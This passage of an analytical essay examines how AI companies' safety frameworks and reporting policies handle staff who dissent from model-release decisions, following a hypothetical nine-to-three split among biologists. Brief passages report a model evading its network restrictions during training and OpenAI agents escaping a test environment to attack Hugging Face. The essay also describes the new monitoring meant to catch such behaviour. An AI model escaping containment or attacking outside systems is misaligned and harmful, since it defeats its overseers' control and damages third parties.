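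AIWI also warned staff at all of these companies that an internal policy does not usually create rights enforceable in court, so even a sincere promise not to retaliate may be of little use to someone who has lost their job. To support this warning, it noted that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most whistleblowers report internally first anyway, and an employer can hardly retaliate against a report it does not know about.

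Anthropic does not appear to publish regular statistics on how many noncompliance reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI says the company informally provided some usage information for a review by METR, and has asked Anthropic to publish such figures regularly. Because its directors receive quarterly updates, Anthropic must already collect at least some of this information. The annual outside review of the RSP's main procedural commitments could check whether the company investigated the reports it received, although the RSP does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

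The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret. A year with no reports could mean that Anthropic had followed its policy, that staff had settled their concerns in conversation, or that staff did not trust the channel. AIWI suggests also publishing the proportion of reporters who stay anonymous, since people who trust a channel have less reason to hide their names.

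## OpenAI: how the Safety Advisory Group's advice reaches leadership and the board

OpenAI places a committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), between the people who test a model and the person who decides whether to release it. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, describes the SAG as "an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". The group judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate, then sends a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

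Suppose the twelve specialists work at OpenAI and again split nine to three, with the minority convinced that a model has reached the High threshold in biology.

### From test scores to a recommendation

Staff compile the automated test scores into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, along with any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how the group interprets them. The three could use these observations to make their point about patient novices. But OpenAI does not specify who decides the final wording when the drafters disagree, and the nine might think a guess about novices is not an observation.

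The SAG can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the automated scores stayed below the levels fixed in advance, the SAG can determine that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. The three should hope for a deep dive, because a laboratory study using harmless materials could partly settle what a novice can do with the model's help.

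When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work, how much risk remains and any notable limitations in the information. The SAG can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants the group to "strive" to keep its recommendations targeted and non-disruptive while reducing the risk, so a member who wants to delay a launch has to argue that no less disruptive measure would be enough.

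Members of the SAG may disagree with each other. OpenAI sets no voting rule for the group, and the group's chair "makes any final decisions needed". If the three reviewers were members and persuaded everyone except the chair, the chair could still conclude on the group's behalf that the model falls short.

OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports made to the SAG, along with the group's "decision and reasoning". The SAG must also give leadership its rationale. The framework, including its appendix on decision-making, does not require anyone to record a minority view within the SAG, count the members who hold it or forward it to leadership. A chair could comply by reporting only the SAG's conclusion and the majority's reasons, though a conscientious chair might do all three anyway, since a good explanation of a decision usually addresses the best objection to it.

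Outside experts have a more secure role in the process than the three reviewers do. The SAG may ask for an independent opinion on the evidence, and if an expert provides one, it "will form part of the analysis" that the group considers. A university biologist who shared the three reviewers' view and gave it in such an opinion could therefore count on the SAG receiving it.

### What leadership can do with the advice

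Leadership can approve or reject the SAG's recommendations, and it makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and deploy. It also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. OpenAI says these terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But they also mean that a member who regularly objects to leadership's launches needs its goodwill to keep her seat.

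Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a release by asking for another study or by never finishing its recommendation.

Such a rule makes sense because, if every decision required the SAG's participation, the group could veto a decision by doing nothing. Leadership may also have to act quickly for safety, and a chief executive should be able to order a pause without waiting for a committee. In September 2026, a model in training got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

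However, the rule also applies outside emergencies, for which OpenAI has a separate fast track, and it covers releasing a model as well as halting one. Leadership does not have to explain to the SAG why it went ahead alone. If the three reviewers convinced the SAG to ask for a two-month laboratory study, the chief executive could still release the model the next day.

Anyone at OpenAI can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Employees who compare the recommendation with what the company did might notice that leadership overruled the SAG. This is a useful check on leadership, but the summary reveals less than the full Risk Report that Anthropic gives to at least 200 staff. OpenAI promises to summarize the recommendation but not the reasoning, so employees could learn of the overruling without learning that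 the SAG's members had disagreed.

OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so readers of a system card could not tell whether the two differed.

### What the first version promised the board

OpenAI's written policy used to give its directors more information about this process. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework in December of that year as a "beta". It gave the central role in testing to a Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations and reported on them to the SAG.

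| | December 2023 beta | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who receives the SAG's advice | Leadership, with the board and the Preparedness team also informed | Leadership |
| Regular reports | Monthly, from the Preparedness team to the SAG, leadership and the board | None specified |
| Documents for the board | "Appropriate documentation", without having to ask | Whatever the Safety and Security Committee requires from leadership |
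| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary, on request |
| Can leadership decide without the SAG? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the board reverse a decision? | Yes | Yes |

The most important provision missing from the 2025 version is the one that gave the board a copy of the SAG's advice. Under the beta, the SAG chair would forward each case to leadership, "sharing also with" the board, and leadership would then decide. The directors would apparently have seen the advice as early as the chief executive did, so they would have known if he rejected it without being told. Under the 2025 version, they can still reverse his decision, but they first have to find out that he rejected the advice.

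OpenAI did not include this in its list of changes for version 2. It listed giving less priority to safety drills, which the beta had recommended at least once a year, but described the changes to governance only as a clarification. The company said that more frequent releases required testing methods that could keep up, and a monthly report to the board may have seemed too slow. By 2025 it also had a board committee for safety, which may have made the separate copies seem redundant.

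The beta gave dissenting members of the SAG no more protection than its successor does. The chair forwarded one set of proposed next steps with one rationale, and nobody had to attach the views of members who disagreed.

The earlier version gave people who objected to the framework itself more opportunity to make their case. Any team that wanted to change the framework could argue for the change in its report, with a summary of the evidence for it "and evidence against". The three reviewers could have challenged the threshold's focus on novices through their team, and the SAG chair would have forwarded their argument to leadership and the board. In version 2, the SAG still reviews proposed changes, but OpenAI no longer says who may propose them or asks for the evidence on both sides.

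### What the directors see now

The board committee is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI announced in May 2024. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. The SSC became independent in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) explains how the committee should work.

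Company leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. If leadership agreed with the nine, it would presumably present their conclusion, and it has no duty to mention the three. The committee can require reports from leadership, and it could ask for the SAG's documented reasoning on any model. But a director who hasn't heard about a disagreement has little reason to ask for the reasoning on that model in particular.

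OpenAI also promised the committee "regular engagement with representatives from OpenAI's safety and security teams". This may be the three reviewers' best chance of reaching a director, because the conversation does not have to go through the chief executive. Their chance depends on who attends, and OpenAI did not specify how it would choose the representatives or whether they could raise a disagreement that their managers considered closed.

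A director who did hear of the objection would have the power to act on it. The SSC and the full board share the authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns, and under the Preparedness Framework the board may reverse leadership's decision or order a different course of action. OpenAI's directors can intervene for any reason they think necessary, such as finding the views of three biologists more convincing than those of nine, whereas Anthropic's board has an explicit vote on a Risk Report only when an argument about rivals' models plays a major role.

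*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reported that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework, the chief executive makes the final decision and the board "may" reverse it. The directors can therefore stop a release, but the article's claim is misleading if it means that they must approve one.

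If directors must approve every release, they have to look at the evidence each time, and one of them might ask whether any specialists disagreed. If they can only intervene, a release can go ahead because none of them said anything. OpenAI has said that the SSC reviewed the safety criteria and evaluation results for its 2024 model o1, so the committee has examined individual models with risks far lower than Astra's. It is unclear whether the SSC formally cleared Astra in September 2026 or simply did not stop it.

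Paul Christiano joined the committee the following week. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later founded a research centre on AI alignment. Besides his seat on the nonprofit board, he became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, according to Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

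In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these figures were his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

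His appointment improves the three reviewers' prospects more than any clause in the framework does. He has the technical background to question a safety evaluation, and he does not assume that the company's judgement is sound. He can also require leadership to produce documents if the committee supports him. But he still has to find out that the three reviewers exist, and his expertise is in alignment, not biology.

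### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

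The newer document mostly refers readers to the older one's appendix for who makes decisions, and it contains nothing on dissent. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European purposes, so they are a second group that could in principle hear staff objections, but OpenAI gives staff no way to raise objections with them.

Two passages could still help the three reviewers. In the first, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Under that approach, the reviewers would only have to show that the tests leave open the possibility that the model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, rather than prove that it can. That is much easier when nobody has tested novices. However, the passage describes OpenAI's past practice and does not commit it to doing the same next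 time.

The second is a duty to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". In the example, the case for releasing the model holds only if novices give up when it makes mistakes. The three could ask the company to list this as a condition. If it did, the record would keep their objection as an assumption that someone could later check, even after they lost the argument. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification, but OpenAI does not have to accept suggestions from other staff.

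### The rewrite after Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A good procedure for dissent might catch a misjudgement like that if somebody notices it at the time.

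When OpenAI announced the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August, it said its new safety measures were part of a general tightening of standards as its models improved and not solely a response to the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it described at the time were technical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, they included monitors designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and tighter isolation of the systems that run its models. These measures would help the company notice a misbehaving model, but they don't help an employee who thinks the SAG has misjudged a model.

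The new framework does not appear to have been published. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By OpenAI's own determination, Astra reached that level on 1 September 2026, when the 2025 text was still the latest version. An employee could hardly report this as noncompliance, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the document, not that it would. At the end of September, the company issued guidelines for one stage of training and said that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It is not clear whether that will be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

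OpenAI had reorganised the staff who assess these risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added the company's reply that "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times did not withdraw its account.

The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe the facts. Both say that different senior staff are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI added that the leaders of this work all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

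The change could help or hurt the three reviewers. The specialists may now work more closely with the engineers who build the models, and The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But the head of a central team is also an obvious person for a dissenter to persuade, because their job is to take catastrophic risk seriously across every subject. If the biology lead sides with the nine, the three now have to take their case to the head of safety, who has many other responsibilities.

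OpenAI's fullest recent account of its procedures is its 18 November 2026 post on managing frontier risk. Since the attack, the company has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG and "overseen by" the SSC.

The word "may" is weaker than the requirement in the 2025 framework, under which the SAG reviews the reports for every deployment in scope. The difference may be innocent, since the post also covers decisions during research, and the SAG presumably does not need to see all of those. But someone who read only the post would not know that the SAG has to review anything.

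A safety case could make dissent easier to express. It lists its claims one by one, so the three could identify exactly which one they reject, such as the claim that a novice could not recover from the model's mistakes. Someone would then have to defend that claim or leave a visible gap in the argument, at least if OpenAI lets people outside the drafting team comment.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

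In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) rated how strongly each passage of the framework pushes the people it addresses to act. On their scale, a passage can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found requests but no demands, which are the only passages that leave no way to avoid the action.

Their evidence on decision-making comes mainly from the passages discussed above. Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendations or decide without the SAG's advice, so the framework "allows" the chief executive to override all safety advice. They classify the board's oversight as a request for accountability.

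This result follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues observe that the framework is materially no more than a PDF file, and by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. They also state that the chief executive co-leads the SSC, but OpenAI's September 2024 announcement names Kolter as chair and does not list the chief executive as a member.

The board's power to reverse decisions weakens this argument. If the directors can overrule the chief executive, his rejection of the SAG's advice is not final. A board that governs a company can ordinarily overrule its chief executive, whatever the safety framework says.

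The board can reverse leadership's decision, but it may not use that power. Under the framework, the directors "may" act "where necessary", but leadership has no specific duty to tell them that it rejected the SAG's advice. They may also be acting after the release, or they might agree with the chief executive. So Coggins and colleagues seem right that the framework does not guarantee any particular protection, but wrong if they mean that it leaves the chief executive unchecked. Their criticism would have applied less to the beta, because the board received the SAG's advice along with leadership and could see when leadership departed from it.

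This debate leaves out the three reviewers' problem. Coggins and colleagues worry that a chief executive might override the SAG, and the board's power addresses that worry. In the example, however, the SAG agrees with the nine and the chief executive accepts its advice, so a director who examined the decision would find the SAG and leadership in complete agreement.

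## OpenAI: the policy for raising concerns and the 2024 exit agreements

The three reviewers at OpenAI have lost their argument before the SAG and the chief executive, but they have one more route, the company-wide Raising Concerns Policy. Section 5.1 of the Preparedness Framework lets any employee use this policy to raise concerns about potential violations of the framework "or about its implementation". The reviewers know of no violation, so they would have to rely on the word "implementation", which OpenAI does not define.

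The framework's appendix gives them some support. It makes the SAG responsible for overseeing "design, implementation, and adherence", so implementing the framework is apparently different from obeying it. Applying a threshold to a particular model seems clearly to be implementation, so an employee could raise a concern about a badly judged determination. But the appendix also makes leadership responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework, where the word refers to practical work such as building safeguards. Under that narrower meaning, an employee could complain that the biology team had too few people, but not that it reached the wrong answer.

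The broader meaning seems more natural, but it would only let the reviewers submit their objection, without obliging OpenAI to investigate it. What happens after they submit it depends on the Raising Concerns Policy.

### What changed in 2026

Section 5.1 links to the policy's first public version, from October 2024. In it, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but it referred concerns about business or policy decisions, expressly including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. The three reviewers' objection would probably have gone back to the people who had just outvoted them. OpenAI also asked staff not to conduct their own investigations, which makes sense for suspected fraud but might have discouraged a biologist from running another test to support her argument.

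In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy for raising concerns explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not involve a violation of any specific policy. The 2024 text does not appear to include this. Its only entry on AI safety covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies.

The current version, which OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January 2026, does cover such concerns. It creates an "AI Safety Concerns" category, which includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. Examples include inadequate protections and "emerging risk from new model capabilities". The second example describes the three reviewers' objection well, so they no longer need to argue about the meaning of "implementation".

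AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 text, and judged that the revised text at least partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the criticisms.

### How OpenAI would handle the objection

OpenAI wants staff to first discuss safety concerns as part of their normal work, because resolving them often takes a lot of context. If that fails, employees, interns and contractors can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance manages. The general rules do not mention former employees, but an appendix extends the policy's protections to them where European law requires it.

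The policy might discourage the three reviewers from filing at all. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The next paragraph encourages them to speak up if a decision raises safety concerns. A confident reviewer would probably file after reading this, but the earlier passage might deter a hesitant one.

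Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line and still exchange messages with Compliance. OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. The 2024 version of the policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 version does not. The omission matters for staff in a small group, where colleagues could more easily work out who made a report.

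Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. OpenAI describes the goal as determining whether "the right decision makers" are making or have made the decision "based on sufficient information". The review is not meant to decide whether the model is dangerous.

The outcome therefore depends on what the SAG saw. If the Capabilities Report left out the argument about patient novices, Compliance could conclude that the SAG lacked important information and send it the argument. This would be an improvement, because the Preparedness Framework does not require anyone to tell the SAG about a minority view among the specialists. But if the SAG had read the argument and rejected it, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision and end the review, even if the SAG was wrong.

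The outcome could also depend on which experts Compliance consults. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not specify whether they come from inside or outside the company. If Compliance consults the company's own biologists, it may ask some of the nine whether the three have a valid concern. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator to a misconduct report, but it makes no such promise for safety concerns.

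Compliance can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This gives staff a written route to directors who can reverse the decision, but Compliance decides whether to use it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found no right of appeal and no way for staff who disagree with the outcome to take a concern directly to the committee.

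OpenAI does not promise the three an answer to their argument. Compliance will tell them when the review has finished and will communicate the outcome "to the extent appropriate". The policy's section on safety concerns has no deadline, so a review could continue past the release. AIWI praised OpenAI for aiming to acknowledge reports within two business days and provide an update within 30, but those times appear under the procedure for misconduct.

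OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. Retaliation includes demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation, but not "honest feedback or performance management". If one of the three belonged to the SAG and leadership declined to renew her term after she filed a report, she might call this retaliation, while leadership might say that it wanted fresh perspectives. AIWI adds that OpenAI does not rule out invoking attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could make her case harder to prove.

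### Reporting a broken rule

Suppose instead that a colleague discovers that the evaluators skipped a required test. In section 5.1, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" potential noncompliance. But it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework among its safety concerns, and its review of such concerns is "not considered a formal investigation". OpenAI's examples of misconduct include only intentional violations of its AI safety policies.

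If the evaluators forgot the test, Compliance would apparently review whether the right people had enough information. If they skipped it knowingly, an investigator would collect documents, interview people and determine whether they broke a rule. The board's Audit Committee might also hear of it. Before she reports, the colleague may have no way of knowing whether the evaluators skipped the test deliberately.

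OpenAI could reconcile the two documents by treating the Compliance review as an appropriate investigation, but that would make the promise in section 5.1 weaker than it sounds. The 2024 policy listed violations of AI safety policies alongside fraud and bribery, and did not require the safety violations to be intentional.

Staff have another route after a safety incident. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" as one way the company detects such incidents, which it then investigates under a separate response plan. An engineer who saw a model escape its test environment could use this route. The three reviewers have no incident to report because they are warning about something that has not happened.

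### What employees can see

An employee outside the biology team may share the three reviewers' worry but know little about the tests. Under section 5.1, she can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, but she has to know that these exist to ask for it. OpenAI sets no deadline for providing the summary and does not specify who writes it.

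A summary may not contain what she needs. For example, it might report that the model scored 60% on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The model could get that score by failing on the steps that matter most, or by failing at random and giving the right answer when someone asks again. Only random failure supports the three reviewers, and she would have to read the model's answers to tell which it was.

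OpenAI can also withhold highly sensitive information, which in biology may well include the answers themselves. There are good reasons to restrict detailed instructions for handling a pathogen, even inside the company, but the restriction means fewer people can notice a mistake in the subject where one could be most dangerous.

This also limits the Raising Concerns Policy. An employee who wants to persuade Compliance that the SAG lacked sufficient information needs some idea of what the SAG received, and the summary may not include that. If she looked for the underlying results without permission, she could commit misconduct, since the policy lists improper system access and mishandling restricted data as examples.

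The three have an advantage here because they worked on the evaluation. They know the results and what the draft report contained, but may not know what else the SAG considered.

### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line in April 2024. The following month, the public learned that the company had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their vested equity (shares they had already earned). A former employee who criticised OpenAI could lose a large part of what she had earned there.

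This would have affected the three reviewers even while they still worked at OpenAI. An employee who can resign and explain why has some influence over a manager who wants to avoid a public dispute, but she has much less if she would lose her shares by speaking.

After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. It had done so by the time current and former staff of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter in June. TechRepublic dates the letter to about two weeks after the revelations. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed it, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear other retaliation for disclosing information, such as being fired and sued.

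On 14 July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and made workers waive their rights to whistleblower compensation. The whistleblowers argued that these terms broke federal law.

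In the policy it published that October, OpenAI stated that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns to the SEC or giving the agency documents. The 2026 version also lets staff report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The listed authorities include Congress and the California Attorney General, who can receive reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. Neither version mentions the compensation that workers had allegedly waived.

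By late 2025, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements, where the company and a current or former employee promise not to criticise each other. It did not mention any exception in these agreements for safety concerns. If one of the three signed such an agreement while settling a dispute with OpenAI, she might be unable to criticise its safety decisions in public. Anthropic's non-disparagement commitment would protect her in that situation.

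As at Anthropic, the other two could leave and criticise the decision in public, but they could not freely publish the evidence. When OpenAI (2026) announced the 2026 policy, it said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The reviewers could take test results to a government agency more safely than to a journalist, because the policy lists media leaks as misconduct and OpenAI acknowledges only in the European appendix that the law may sometimes protect disclosures to the press.

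The policy also does not count independent safety researchers as an outside authority, even if they know more about the subject than any agency. This mattered in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company accused them of violating its policies on handling sensitive information. The employees alleged that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to third-party safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

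Outsiders cannot judge these accounts without knowing what the employees shared. Even if OpenAI is right, a reviewer now has reason to hesitate before asking an outside biologist for a second opinion. The former employees warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their colleagues.

### Scope and use

OpenAI's public policy covers more than Anthropic's, because staff can use it to object to a safety decision without alleging that anyone broke a rule. Anthropic's unpublished policies may be broader in one respect. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that they covered misleading communications to outsiders about AI capabilities, an option OpenAI did not select. Anthropic also makes stronger commitments about the noncompliance reports it accepts, whereas OpenAI does not promise to formally investigate safety concerns or report regularly to its directors. The three reviewers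 would have a clearer right to file a concern at OpenAI, but at Anthropic their criticism of a draft Risk Report should have reached the chief executive before the decision.

OpenAI gave no figures on how often staff use the policy, either in the two versions of it or in the 2026 announcement. AIWI found no commitment in the current policy to report on whistleblowing activity to the board, employees or the public, though OpenAI may do so in practice. In its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust those policies. That claim is about the whole industry, so it does not show how OpenAI's staff regard the 2026 version. It would help if OpenAI disclosed how many safety concerns staff raise, and especially if it also disclosed how many Compliance sent to the Safety and Security Committee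 and how many led to a different decision.

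## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon: what their frameworks say about objections

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that staff can use to criticise a safety decision, although neither promises to answer the criticism. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have published much less. Of these five, only Microsoft invites employees in its framework to raise concerns about the framework through existing channels. Meta was still designing a channel when it published its framework. xAI removed its framework's promises to staff in June 2026. Google DeepMind and Amazon offer staff no channel in their frameworks.

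These frameworks are weak evidence of what happens inside the companies. A framework is a short public document, and a large company may handle staff concerns well under unpublished policies. But employees cannot cite an unpublished policy in public, and outsiders cannot check whether the company follows it.

### The five documents

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and the company's *Frontier Safety* web page listed nothing newer in July. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), is the second version of a document formerly called the Frontier AI Framework. The current framework from xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, took effect on 30 June and replaced one that xAI (2025) had last updated on 30 December. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*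 (2026) dates from February and shares only its title with the OpenAI document. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated but apparently goes back to the Paris AI summit of early 2025. These appear to be the latest versions.

Some of the frameworks are also compliance documents. xAI said in December that its framework complied with California's frontier AI law. Microsoft revised its framework after California and New York passed such laws and the European Union finalised its code of practice.

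| Company, document and date | Decision maker | Staff channel | Record of dissent | Forwarding to the board | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | None | None required | None specified | Aims to tell governments about a model past a threshold that poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public |
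| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2, April 2026 | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | A planned protocol for noncompliance and serious danger, with anonymity | Reports must disclose known problems with the tests, but not who disagreed | General board oversight of compliance | A report with each release, including the reasons for deployment |
| xAI, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, June 2026 | Not named | "Employee escalation" of incidents | None required | Board not mentioned | Incident reports to authorities where the law requires them |
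| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2026 | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Existing company channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation | Evaluations must state concerns about their own validity | General board oversight | The model's capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations and risk rating |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, undated | Senior leadership | None | None required | Board not mentioned | Information about the safety evaluation in the model's documentation |

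### Who decides

Suppose the three biologists work at each of these companies in turn, and each time nine colleagues outnumber them. They first need to know whom to persuade.

At Microsoft, staff document the model's risk before and after safeguards and write a recommendation, which must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", then decide whether to approve it. They must also assess whether the recommendation reflects a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can ultimately do. An executive who took that duty seriously might ask whether anyone on the team thought the tests fell short. A delegate might ask too, but would probably have less authority to delay a launch.

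At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level, based on tests that usually use a version without safeguards. Meta's framework is less clear about who approves deployment. One passage gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer "or" the director, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so would probably need to persuade that officer to stop a release.

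Amazon gives the "go/no-go decision" to its senior leadership. Those involved include the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model, who presumably wants it to launch. They also include the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel, who have less of a stake in the launch but may know little about biology.

Once a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company does not specify whether this is a council, a committee or a single executive. Its staff may know, but readers of the framework cannot tell whether the people who decide are independent of those who built the model. In version 3.1, the company added a one-paragraph section on governance, stating that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". A blog analysis,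 *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This criticism seems fair. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", which is a good reason to explain who makes those judgements.

xAI does not name a decision maker either. It commits to proceeding only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and describes the final decision as an overall judgement on all the evidence. It also assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, without specifying whether a risk owner can stop a release. The three reviewers might look for whoever owns the biology risk, but they could not tell from the framework whether that person's agreement would change anything.

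### When leadership hears only about dangerous models

At Google DeepMind and Amazon, the three may be overruled before their objection reaches anyone senior, because whether leadership must be involved depends partly on the conclusion they dispute.

Google DeepMind first assesses whether a model has reached a threshold. If it concludes that the model has not, it deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. The framework requires the governance function to review the remaining risk only when a model has reached a threshold. So if the nine win the argument about the biology tests, that review is not required, and the people who can stop the release may never learn that three specialists disagreed.

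Amazon's rule is similar. The evaluation team must report any evaluation that exceeds a threshold to senior leadership. Amazon also reviews test results during the launch process, but it does not specify who reviews them for a model that stays below the threshold. People outside the team could see only a short note that the model passed its biology tests.

This makes some sense, since a large company tests many models and its executives cannot study every one. But the dangerous mistakes are those where evaluators wrongly conclude that a model falls short of the danger threshold, and leadership will not hear about them if the rule involves it only when evaluators report danger. Either company could fix this with little extra work by also sending leadership the cases where specialists disagree, even if the majority considers the model safe.

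Each framework's details give the three some room to argue. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which concern significant harm on a smaller scale. Each set includes a biology threshold that covers help to people with low to medium resources. If the three can't convince their colleagues that the model could contribute to a severe attack, they might still convince them that it creates a material risk of a smaller one. The governance function would then have to judge the remaining risk before an external release.

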